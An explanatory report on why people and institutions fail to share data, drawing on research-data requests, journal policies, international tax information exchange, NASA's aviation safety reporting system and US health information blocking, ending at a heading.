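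Legal and ethical objections to sharing data can be genuine. Patients may have joined a study only on the understanding that their records would not be shared. One PLOS author said he was forbidden to pass his data to third parties and would not have published there had he known about the journal's rule. But these objections can also be convenient excuses. Four authors whom Hussey contacted cited ethics, although their own articles promised data on request. When he offered to keep the data private, three of them either said they had lost it or stopped replying. Tedersoo and colleagues offered to accept anonymised data but never received any.

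Scientists also worry that someone else will use their data to publish a finding first. One of the PLOS authors wanted to finish more analyses before sharing. If this fear explained much of the withholding, researchers with the newest papers should share least, because they have the most left to publish. Tedersoo and colleagues found no sign of this. Researchers supplied data in 63% of cases for papers from 2018 and 2019, compared with 44% for papers from 2010 to 2017, though the difference was not statistically significant.

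### Whether authors withhold data to hide mistakes

People who fear that a reanalysis will expose an error are unlikely to say so. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, therefore looked for errors in the papers themselves. They recalculated the p-values of 1,148 results in 49 of the articles whose data had been requested in 2005. The requests had produced data for 21 of these articles but not for the other 28. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

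The papers contained 49 misreported p-values, 36 of them in those whose authors had withheld data. Seven papers presented at least one nonsignificant result as significant, and none of their authors had shared data. The evidence was also weaker in papers whose authors withheld data, with an average p-value of 0.012, compared with 0.008 where authors shared.

Fear of correction could explain this pattern, but Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar pointed out that carelessness could too. Researchers who keep their files in order may make fewer mistakes and find it easier to send data. Many of these errors may also have been copying slips, and authors who didn't suspect them would have had no reason to fear their discovery.

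Later researchers could not confirm the link. Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues found no support for it in three larger studies published in 2017. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, repeated the 2011 analysis on other papers and tested whether the result depended on how they did the analysis. They found no robust evidence that authors who withhold data make more of these errors. Some authors may still withhold data to avoid correction. These studies could detect only inconsistencies visible in the published text, so a serious mistake in the data itself would stay hidden as long as the authors withheld the data.

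### Reminders and badges

If people fail to share mainly because they forget, a reminder should help. Maruani and colleagues tested this on the legal duty to post clinical-trial results on the US public register. They chose trials of products already on the market with at least one US site, according to *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2014). They randomly assigned the investigators of 190 trials to receive emails about the requirement and those of another 189 to receive none.

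After three months, 19% of trials in the reminded group and 13% of the others had results on the register, a difference that could have been due to chance. After six months, the figures were 24% and 14%, so trials in the reminded group were 1.7 times as likely to have results posted (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.6). The reminder email produced about one extra set of results for every ten trials, a worthwhile gain for little effort, but about three-quarters of the reminded group still had no results posted.

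A German trial registry had similar success with a smaller task, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. Five weeks after the registry sent reminders to complete draft registrations, registration was complete for 11% of the trials contacted, compared with 4% of those that received no message. The emails may have worked by jogging people's memory or by suggesting that someone was now watching, but the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

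The journal *Psychological Science* began to offer authors a small reward for making their data public, an "open data" badge on the paper. The proportion of papers with public data then rose from 1.5% to 39%. But *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* notes that the journal introduced four other measures in the same year, so the badge may not have caused the rise.

In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) randomly allocated 160 papers under review at the medical journal to two equal groups. Authors in both groups received an email about data sharing, and one group's email also offered a badge for sharing. After exclusions, mostly of papers the journal had rejected, data were public for 2 of 57 papers with the offer and 2 of 54 without it (odds ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.1 to 9.0).

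Rowhani-Farid and colleagues' badge trial fell short of the 171 papers they had wanted in each group, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. But if badges had raised sharing to the 39% seen at *Psychological Science*, about 22 authors in the badge group would have made their data public, and only two did. More than half the papers in each group stated that data was available on request, a promise that took much less work than preparing a file.

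### Depositing the data before publication

Journals can avoid relying on promises to share data later by asking for the data before they publish. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, studied what happened when the psychology journal *Cognition* changed from encouraging authors to share data to requiring it at publication. Before the change, 25% of 417 articles said that data was available. Afterwards, 78% of 174 did. Among the articles that said so, the share with data that another researcher could in principle use also rose, from 22% to 62%. Usable data therefore accompanied about 6% of all articles before the change and about 49% after it.

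No reminder or badge trial produced a gain of that size, although *Cognition* had no randomly chosen comparison group and openness was growing in psychology generally. The rule itself probably caused much of the gain. Before publication, the author still has the data, remembers what the labels mean and wants the journal to publish the paper. An editor can also check whether a file is there. All of these advantages may be gone a few years later.

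Journals may not enforce a data-sharing rule even when they have the power to. Half the *Cognition* articles had no usable data after the change, although the journal could have held them back. In March 2014, PLOS made refusal to share data grounds for rejection and reserved the right to correct or retract a paper if restrictions came to light later, according to *Data Access for the Open Access Literature*. But Hussey knew of no journal that rejected new papers from authors who had broken an earlier promise to share data.

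Rules on clinical trials also seem to work better when they require more than a statement. Florian Naudet and colleagues (2018) sought the data from 37 randomised trials in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both required authors to share it. They obtained it for 17 (46%) and could fully reproduce the main results of 14. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* covers a group of journals that adopted a policy requiring only a statement about sharing. Researchers obtained data for 2 of 65 trials from before the policy and 2 of 65 from after it. The teams behind five of the later trials had promised data on request, but none replied. The journals differ in other ways too, so the policies may not explain the whole gap.

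Outsiders may still need to ask questions after data are deposited. Hardwicke and colleagues tried to reproduce results from 35 *Cognition* articles with usable data, and in 24 of them at least one number did not match. After the original authors helped, the number of such articles fell to 13. Still, answering a question about a file is easier than finding the file. For patients' records, a repository can keep the data private and let a committee decide who may use it. Savage and Vickers also suggested delaying release so that those who collected the data could publish from it first.

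### From scientists to institutions

Most of these promises came from individuals, who can lose data when they lose a laptop or change jobs. An institution should lose less data because it can keep archives and assign someone to answer requests, but it can also add obstacles. In four cases, Hussey appealed to the research data manager at the author's university, where university policy required sharing. Eight months after his first emails, three of these negotiations were still going on. The proposed terms would have required the signatures of both universities' presidents and allowed Hussey only to repeat the published analyses. In the fourth case, the author had left, and the university had little power to make a former employee comply.

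The people asking were also mostly strangers, and authors lost nothing by ignoring them. Agencies that regularly exchange data know each other and may need a favour in return. Familiarity seems to help a little. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026), a study of 377 email requests, found that authors were more likely to answer people they knew. Hussey found in Tedersoo and colleagues' data that acquaintances had supplied data for 6 of 12 articles and strangers for about 40% of 272, but the difference is too small to establish much. Hussey himself knew many of the people he wrote to, but he had criticised research in their field, which may have made them more reluctant.

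The stakes were also lower than in intelligence or industry. Releasing an old psychology data set rarely endangers an informant or helps a competitor, so an agency or company will often have stronger reasons to refuse. It may also have stronger reasons to agree, if withholding could lead to deaths or end a valuable partnership. The 7% and 39% rates are therefore poor forecasts of what institutions would do. Lost files, unprepared data and other causes that have little to do with secrecy are more likely to affect institutions too. The armed forces, for example, failed to send fingerprint cards that they had no evident wish to hide.

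## Changes of rule in tax and aviation

Authors supplied far more usable data to *Cognition* once the journal required them to share it before publication. Governments have also changed their rules on sharing, with much more at stake. Tax authorities used to ask one another about individual bank accounts and now send each other long lists of accounts every year. The US aviation regulator handed its programme for collecting reports of mistakes to an agency that could not punish anyone. Sharing increased greatly after each change, though the new rule may not be the only cause.

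### Tax treaties for exchange on request

French banks report their customers' interest income to the French tax office, which makes it hard to hide, but Swiss banks had no such duty to France. From the late 1990s, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets international tax standards, urged tax havens to sign treaties that would let foreign tax authorities ask for bank information. Most havens declined. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 governments threatened sanctions against havens with fewer than 12 such treaties, and within five days every haven had promised to comply. By the end of the year they had signed more than 300, as Johannesen and Zucman recount in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014).

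The treaties provided for sharing only on request. France had to name a taxpayer and have well-documented grounds for suspicion, and it could not ask Switzerland for a list of French account holders. A tax authority therefore had to know much of what it wanted to find out before it could ask. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties. In 2008, one Swiss bank admitted that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different one of those clients, the requests would have covered fewer than 5% of them.

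Havens could also reach the target of 12 treaties without agreeing to share much useful information. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, and these did nothing to help the countries that were losing tax revenue.

### What the treaties did to bank deposits

Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from central banks. The figures showed how much the residents of each country held in the banks of 13 havens, quarter by quarter, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The two economists then estimated this equation for each pair of a country and a haven, such as France and Switzerland:

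log(deposits) = α + β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect

Here "treaty" is 1 if the pair can exchange bank information in that quarter and 0 if not. The pair effect accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as a French preference for Swiss banks over Macao's. The quarter effect accounts for shocks that hit every pair at once. β is the change in deposits after a treaty compared with pairs that had none. The estimate was −0.116, a fall in deposits of about 11%.

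Many of these deposits belong to companies, which the treaties did not threaten. If tax evaders own about half, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, evaders' deposits fell by only about 22%.

Much of the rest seems to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, but had no such effect in havens that did. Deposits rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits across all havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. In one secretly taped conversation, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

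The deposits that banks hold with one another did not change, although they should have shrunk if a general decline in the havens that signed treaties had caused the 11% fall. The evidence that money moved between havens is weaker, because Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect the movement when they allowed for separate yearly shocks to every country and every haven.

Depositors may have been reacting to the news of a treaty more than to any exchange of data. Some havens changed their domestic law so that existing treaties covered bank information, which had the same legal effect as a new treaty but attracted less attention. Deposits did not measurably change in response. A written commitment can evidently change people's behaviour for a while even if almost no data is exchanged.

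Tax treaties with Switzerland did not make account holders noticeably more honest. French residents earned 324 million Swiss francs in interest there in 2011 and declared about 10% of it. Across the European Union, the declared share rose no faster in countries with a Swiss treaty than in those without one. These figures may miss a stronger response among people who hid behind shell companies, because the statistics assign their money to places such as Panama. A treaty may have cut those deposits by as much as 45%, but this estimate is rougher and needs more assumptions.

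### Automatic exchange

The US Congress took a different approach in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks and investment funds to identify customers who are American taxpayers. Every year they must report each of these customers' name, address, taxpayer number, account balance and account income, either to the US tax authority or, more often, to their own government, which passes the data on. If a foreign institution does not take part, anyone in the United States who pays it interest, dividends or certain other income must withhold 30% of the payment.

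This penalty avoids much of the detection problem in the two-developer game, because a bank's failure to join is on record and nobody has to catch it hiding an account. It is much harder to catch a bank that joins and then leaves out a few customers.

The OECD's Common Reporting Standard, released in 2014, applies the same idea among many countries. International Tax Review's *OECD reveals all about new global standard* explains that financial institutions report foreign residents' accounts to their own governments, which exchange the data every year. The data includes balances, income and, for many shell companies, the people who control them. Governments normally send it within nine months of the end of the year.

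The standard has no equivalent of the 30% withholding. Each government sets its own penalties for banks that fail to report, and the Global Forum, an OECD-backed body, reviews how well governments apply the rules. Governments that fall short also risk being put on the European Union's tax blacklist. The Global Forum asked its members to start exchanging data in 2017 or 2018 but excused developing countries without a financial centre, according to the OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings*. It also checks whether each country can keep the data safe, before and after the country starts receiving it, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard*.

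By late 2025, 116 jurisdictions were exchanging data and 13 more had committed to start by 2028. These counts and the 2024 totals below come from the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*. The 2018 and 2019 totals come from a Reuters report quoted in Tax Research UK's *Another campaign win, this time to the tune of €5 trillion* (2020), and the 2023 totals come from McLoone's *Info On €12T In Assets Swapped Last Year, OECD Says* (2024).

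| Year of exchange | Accounts (millions) | Assets (€ trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47 | 5 |
| 2019 | 84 | 10 |
| 2023 | 134 | almost 12 |
| 2024 | 171 | almost 13 |

The totals for automatic exchange include accounts whose owners had always declared them, although Reuters described the assets in the early exchanges as having come to light. The totals also grow when another country joins or more people open accounts abroad. Still, they show that far more data moves automatically than ever moved on request. In 2024, developing countries sent 4,659 requests to other tax authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). Those that took part in automatic exchange received data on 53 million accounts, more than 11,000 for every request.

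Requests are still needed. The 4,659 requests were 43% more than in 2023, perhaps because a list of accounts gives investigators the grounds for suspicion they need to make a request. But a tax office also needs staff who know how to make one. In Asia, eight jurisdictions made 90% of all requests in 2025, Regfollower reported.

### Effects and leaks of automatic exchange

Economists agree that automatic exchange moved money out of tax havens, but they disagree on how much. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimates that it reduced foreigners' deposits there by 11.5%. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019), an OECD paper, puts the reduction at 22%.

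The lower estimate is hardly larger than the effect of treaties on request, which is surprising given how much more data moves. But the most nervous depositors may already have left by then. Deposits are also a poor measure of whether people declare their money, because someone who starts to declare a Swiss account can leave the money in it. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre that Zucman directs, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households still held offshore wealth equal to about 10% of the world's annual output, roughly the same share as a decade earlier. Only about a quarter of that wealth now escaped tax, whereas most of it had before. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe undeclared wealth directly. If it is roughly right, automatic exchange had a much larger effect on what people declared than on where they kept their money.

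Money still escapes through gaps in the standard. The United States has not joined, and under FATCA it sends other countries less information than it receives from them. Casi and her colleagues found signs that some deposits moved to the United States. The standard also leaves out houses, since it covers only financial accounts. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) estimated in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* that about a quarter of the money that left havens because of the standard went into property. Exchange of data on crypto-assets is due to start only in 2027, and 75 jurisdictions have committed to it so far.

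The OECD measures success by the extra tax revenue that governments have identified since 2009, which Regfollower reported as €135 billion. That total doesn't show how much revenue came from automatic exchange, because it includes the eight years before the first exchanges under the standard.

### Why the FAA gave its programme to NASA

Banks can send lists because they already keep records of every account. A pilot may be the only person who knows how close an aircraft came to an accident, and a regulator can't demand a report of an incident it doesn't know about.

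On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

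The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised not to discipline most of those who reported. Pilots had reasons to doubt this promise. The FAA had offered immunity for reports of near-collisions in 1968 but withdrew it at the end of 1971, as its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* announced. Many participants in the earlier programme also believed that the agency had manipulated the data or left some of it out, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme, which ran for about a year "without result".

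The FAA then asked NASA to take over. NASA also researches aviation safety, and it has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA recognised its own role as enforcer would discourage people from trusting the programme. The main organisations of pilots and controllers agreed to recommend the new system to their members after the FAA made minor changes that removed references to particular airlines and aircraft models from the database.

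The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000 a year, while its designers had expected 2,000.

### How the system handles a report

NASA is a trusted intermediary between the people who make mistakes and the FAA, which punishes them. The agency's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure.

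1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident or hazard on a form. A separate strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with a copy to the FAA in both cases and the names left in.
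3. An analyst with experience of that part of aviation reads the report and may telephone the reporter for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. If the report points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can do something about it, such as the FAA.
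6. Staff add selected reports to a public database and use some in studies and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*.

NASA does not verify the reports, so its alerts warn only that a hazard may exist, and it leaves the investigation to the recipients. William Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, thought most people would stop reporting if they saw nothing come of it. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he describes sending each reporter a letter of thanks, blank forms and the latest newsletter within days. By contrast, one British fire service told the Law Commission that it rarely heard what became of its data.

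### Two kinds of immunity

The FAA has agreed not to ask NASA for reporters' names, and since 1979 a regulation has barred the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from one, to punish anyone. Crimes and accidents are the exceptions. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The FAA may still learn of a violation another way, such as from a controller who saw it. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or revealed a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. And the pilot must prove, with the stamped strip, that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should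 have learned of it.

This safe harbour was originally much wider. One report protected everyone involved in the incident, however many violations they had committed before. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but that the immunity had prevented it from pursuing another 116. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

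Bond's opponents replied that the FAA had caused part of the damage itself. According to Eisenbraun, a congressional subcommittee chairman calculated that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. NASA's managers found that only about 3% of reports concerned incidents the FAA was pursuing. The compromise that followed kept the waiver only for the person who filed the report, and the FAA added the condition about earlier violations.

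Pilots kept reporting after the 1979 change. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a figure of about 32,000 reports a year by the late 1990s, which counts against the view that only blanket immunity would persuade pilots to report. Reynard thought such a system might succeed without any waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports themselves. The 1979 change doesn't show whether a waiver is necessary, because it narrowed the waiver without removing it. It may even have raised the number of reports, since each crew member now had to file separately to be safe from penalties.

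### Removing the decision or reducing its cost

Automatic tax exchange works mainly by removing the decision about whether to share data in each case. No French official has to suspect an account holder, and no Swiss official has to judge whether a request is justified. Automating the transfer does little if the sender still decides what to send. The US cyber service was also automatic, but companies could choose whether to contribute, and few members did. Banks had a legal duty to report, and under FATCA their governments also knew that refusal would be expensive. We therefore can't tell how much data automatic exchange would have produced without a penalty.

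The growth in accounts exchanged almost certainly came from the new rules, since banks had no other reason to compile such lists for foreign governments. The improvement in taxpayers' honesty is harder to attribute to the rules. In the same years, governments also prosecuted banks, bought or received leaked client lists and offered evaders reduced penalties for coming forward, and each of these could have persuaded people to declare their accounts.

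In aviation, people still chose whether to report, and NASA's involvement and the waiver made reporting less risky. The handover to NASA nearly isolates the effect of the intermediary, because the FAA had already offered a waiver of discipline in 1975 and pilots still held back from reporting. They apparently did not trust the promise while the agency making it also received the reports. But the handover also brought the support of pilots' organisations and the removal of airlines' names, either of which could have increased reporting. The FAA's version also had only a year to gain people's trust.

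The two methods suit different kinds of data. A government can fine a bank for leaving an account off a list, because an auditor can compare the list with the bank's books. It can't fine a pilot for keeping quiet about a mistake nobody else noticed. Reynard also argued that people who must report tend to do so superficially, while volunteers explain why something went wrong. He was defending his own system and gave no figures, but pilots probably would write less about fatigue or confusion in the cockpit if they were completing a form to satisfy a regulator.

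### More reports and about as many alerts

NASA says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. The latest monthly count, for February 2026, was 8,846, including 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics.

Alerts have not grown in step with reports. NASA issued 130 alerts in the system's first quarter, or about 43 a month, and 36 in February 2026, though monthly reports had grown about eighteenfold. One month is a small sample, and the system may have exposed the most obvious hazards early on. Many of the extra reports may also describe known problems, or come from pilots who mainly want the receipt. Reports that lead to no alert can still reveal a pattern, and Reynard warned that reports that look trivial alone can together point to a serious problem.

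The FAA and others had responded to 108 of the first 130 alerts by the time NASA described them. In 1979, alerts led one major airport to resurface a runway that was slippery when wet and led chart makers to correct outdated information. NASA also credits the system with a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight.

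No one knows whether all this reduced accidents. NASA calls the number prevented "unknowable", while Reynard thought it reasonable to believe that the system had saved lives. American airline flying became much safer over the same period, but the aircraft also became safer. Soon after the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry an alarm that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, which addressed the same danger more directly than reports could.

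Even a change in the number of reports is ambiguous. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's separate scheme for smaller operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, according to the foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The foundation suggested that its members might have been flying more safely, that winter weather might have raised the January figure, or that people might have been reporting less.

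## Surveys and interviews with the people who share

The Air Charter Safety Foundation could count the reports its members sent but had to guess why the number fell. In American health care, researchers have repeatedly asked people what stops them from sharing. Nearly every US hospital now keeps electronic records, so a doctor could in principle read another hospital's notes on a patient within seconds. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, 76% of hospitals could send, receive and find patient records electronically and add outside records to their own. Yet 73% still sent some records by mail or fax, about the same share as in 2018. In a 2024 survey of family doctors, only 13% said that information about patients' medicines often reached them automatically and was easy to find and reconcile with their own records.

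### The ban on information blocking

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets a hospital send a patient's records to another provider for treatment but does not require it to. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 came closer to requiring such sharing by banning "information blocking". The ban covers health care providers, developers of federally certified record software, and the exchanges and networks that carry records between providers. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions*, these groups must not do anything likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires it or an exception applies.

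The exceptions let a hospital withhold data for many legitimate reasons, such as protecting a patient's privacy, preventing harm or having no feasible way to comply with a request. The hospital can also sometimes offer the data in a different manner from the one requested. Federal officials proposed tightening some of these exceptions in December 2025, but their final rule of October 2026 left them unchanged, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

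The law is stricter with software developers than with healthcare providers. A developer or health information exchange breaks the law if it should have known that a practice was likely to interfere with data sharing, while a provider must have known that the practice was both unreasonable and likely to interfere. A hospital that honestly misreads privacy law therefore has a defence that a developer probably lacks.

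The ban took effect in April 2021, but penalties came later. Developers and exchanges could be fined up to $1 million per violation from September 2023, and providers could receive lower payments from federal health programmes from July 2024. Pitman (2026), in *The Wait Is Over*, counted nearly 1,600 complaints and no enforcement by February 2026. That month, the health department announced its first oversight actions, notices asking certain developers to explain possible violations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *TEFCA reaches 500M health records exchanged* (2026). The notices are not penalties, but a developer that receives one can eventually lose its certification or be fined. The department's inspector general was also investigating possible blocking when the October rule came out, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT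 Certification* (2026).

### Who blames whom

Health information exchanges pass records between hospitals and medical practices, usually within one state or region, so the people who run them see many institutions' habits. Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017) surveyed leaders of these exchanges and got 60 replies, a response rate of 57%. Half the respondents said that software developers routinely blocked information, and a quarter said that hospitals did. The developers' most common tactic was selling products that connected poorly with others. Hospitals more often pressed other providers to adopt a particular system. Most of this was still legal, and respondents thought that a ban would be among the most effective remedies.

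Everson, Patel and Adler-Milstein (2021), in *Information blocking remains prevalent at the start of 21st Century Cures Act*, surveyed 106 exchanges between May 2019 and February 2020, before the ban took effect, and 89 (84%) replied. Of these, 55% said that developers blocked information at least sometimes, and 30% said the same of hospitals and other health systems. The earlier survey had asked about routine blocking, so comparing the two does not show whether blocking had become more or less common.

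Answers within the 2019 survey also varied with the wording of the question. *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges*, from ONC, the federal office that wrote the blocking rules, reports that 55% of exchanges said developers blocked information at least sometimes, while 82% said developers at least sometimes charged unreasonable prices that might amount to blocking. A high price may be a way to obstruct data sharing, or it may reflect the cost of building the connection, and the exchange paying it is poorly placed to tell which.

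In the latest surveys, from 2025, the answers depended heavily on who was replying. The exchanges' figures below come from TechTarget's *Health information orgs blame developers for blocking data-sharing* and the hospitals' from ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026).

| Accused of possible blocking | By exchanges | By hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 62% | 9% |
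| Hospitals and other providers | 49% | 13% |
| National networks | 20% | 3% |
| State, regional and local exchanges | 7% | 8% |

Exchanges deal with many hospitals and several developers, so they have more chances to encounter one that blocks information. The hospital survey also counts blocking only if respondents saw it "sometimes" or "often". But respondents' interests may also affect their answers. Exchanges pay fees to developers, and only about a third of exchanges cover their operating costs from participants' fees, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* (2026). The chief information officer usually answers for a hospital, and may not want to criticise software they chose.

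Complaints to the government show a third pattern. *ONC reports 299 information blocking claims since banning the practice*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that 211 of the first 299 were against providers and only 46 against developers. Anyone can complain, including patients, who deal with hospitals much more than with software companies.

People who ignore a survey may also differ from those who answer. In 2025, 76 of 87 exchanges replied, and 71% of those reported at least one instance of possible blocking. If none of the other 11 had seen any, the true figure would be 62%, and if all of them had, it would be 75%. The hospital survey is much less certain because only 50–60% of hospitals reply. Among those that did in 2025, 19% reported blocking by someone. At a 55% response rate, the same two assumptions would put the true figure at about 10% or 55%. ONC gives more weight to replies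 from the kinds of hospital that are least likely to respond, but this helps only if the hospitals that reply resemble hospitals of the same kind that don't.

### Whether blocking declined after the ban

The share of hospitals reporting any information blocking fell from 42% in 2021 to 19% in 2025. Part of this drop may come from a change in the questionnaire. An earlier edition of ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* explains that hospitals rated providers in a list with developers and networks in 2021, but the survey asked about providers separately in 2022. The share reporting blocking by providers fell from 36% to 12% between those years. The ban may also have changed what respondents meant by "information blocking", since the legal definition no longer covers conduct that fits an exception.

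Other results suggest that the decline was partly real. Hospitals also answered a question about specific practices, and the share that had seen other providers refuse to exchange patient information fell from 26% to 6%. Among exchanges, the share that thought some or most developers engaged in blocking fell from 55% in 2019 to 27% in 2025, while the share that thought the same of hospitals hardly changed, from 24% to 28%. Developers face larger fines and a stricter legal test than hospitals, so this difference is what one would expect if the threat of penalties mattered, even before anyone had paid one.

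But exchange was also becoming easier. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of hospitals sending records through national networks rose from 35% to 75%. One such network, a voluntary federal scheme called TEFCA, had carried about 10 million records by January 2025 and nearly 500 million by February 2026. Better connections could have reduced blocking, or complaints about it, without any ban. The surveys have no comparison group of hospitals or developers not covered by the law, so they can't separate the effect of the ban from that of better connections.

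### Trust and authority in government agencies

*Cross-Agency Collaboration in New Zealand* (Lips, O'Neill and Eppel, 2011) examines eight cases in which agencies worked jointly with refugees, offenders or people who needed several services. The researchers interviewed about 70 professionals and sat in on meetings. In every case, people shared information with those they trusted to use it with discretion, and a job title did not guarantee that trust. Some police officers were reluctant to give case information to police colleagues who assessed applications for electronically monitored bail, because they wrongly thought those colleagues worked for the probation service.

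New Zealand's Privacy Act seemed workable in most of the cases. Staff shared what a colleague needed to know, usually with the client's signed consent. Police and prison staff could also rely on Principle 11, which allows disclosure to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to health or safety. Staff in agencies that provided benefits and similar services did not think this exception covered them, and when in doubt they kept information to themselves. As a result, an official might meet a prisoner without knowing that he had assaulted female officers. Some staff passed on warnings anyway, and one interviewee said that "if staff break the law, they do it for the right reasons."

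Lips and colleagues recommended giving service agencies legal backing similar to Principle 11. The principle they quote applies to any agency that holds personal information, so these agencies may already have had more protection in dangerous cases than their staff realised. The principle would not have helped with needs that were serious but not urgent. One refugee kept missing appointments until staff made a home visit and found a double amputee who needed support the agency had not known about. Agreed protocols for applying the act helped in several cases, partly because drawing them up brought the agencies together.

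A national US survey of public managers and others involved in sharing projects in public health and criminal justice examined whether clear roles and responsibilities helped the projects succeed. Five factors played a significant part: the use of formal authority, respect for each organisation's autonomy, communication skills, the diversity of the participating organisations, and "boundary objects", such as a shared form or diagram that different professions can use. Authority and autonomy can coexist if a manager assigns the tasks but leaves each agency in charge of its own data. The finding on authority fits the 9/11 Commission's view that nobody was in charge of the al-Mihdhar case. However, the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined success, and people who remember a project as a success may also remember it as better organised than it was.

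### Five kinds of barrier

| Barrier | What respondents described | How common |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Privacy laws prevent providers from exchanging data | 33% of South Carolina hospitals (2020) |
| **Technology** | Exchange between different developers' systems is difficult | 65% of South Carolina hospitals (2020) |
| **Cost** | Developers charge unreasonable fees | 59% of exchanges (2025) |
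| **Trust** | Staff withhold information from people they do not trust | All eight New Zealand cases |
| **Rivalry** | Hospitals favour their own business partners when they exchange data | 42% of exchanges (2025) |

*Successes and Barriers of Health Information Exchange Participation Across Hospitals* reports the South Carolina figures, which come from 40 hospitals. One of the hospitals' two most common complaints, at 68%, was that they couldn't find contact details for the provider who should receive the record. This complaint fits none of these headings well.

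Such percentages measure how many respondents recognise a barrier, which can differ greatly from how much data it stops. A missing address might delay one record in a hundred at most hospitals, while a few hospitals that cite privacy law might be withholding every psychiatric record. Respondents are also likely to choose from the barriers listed on the form. Patel and colleagues present hospitals' answers on seven barriers, none of them legal. Fewer hospitals called each barrier "major" in 2025 than in 2023, but at least two-thirds still called each one major or minor.

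Rivalry is especially hard to measure by asking people about it, because few will admit to withholding a patient's record for commercial reasons. ONC found indirect evidence of it in the 2019 survey, where exchanges reported more blocking in regions with more competition between developers. Gal-Or and Ghose predict more sharing between close competitors, but they assume that sharing attracts customers. A developer may instead fear that making records easy to move will help a hospital switch to another company's software.

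### When the law is an excuse

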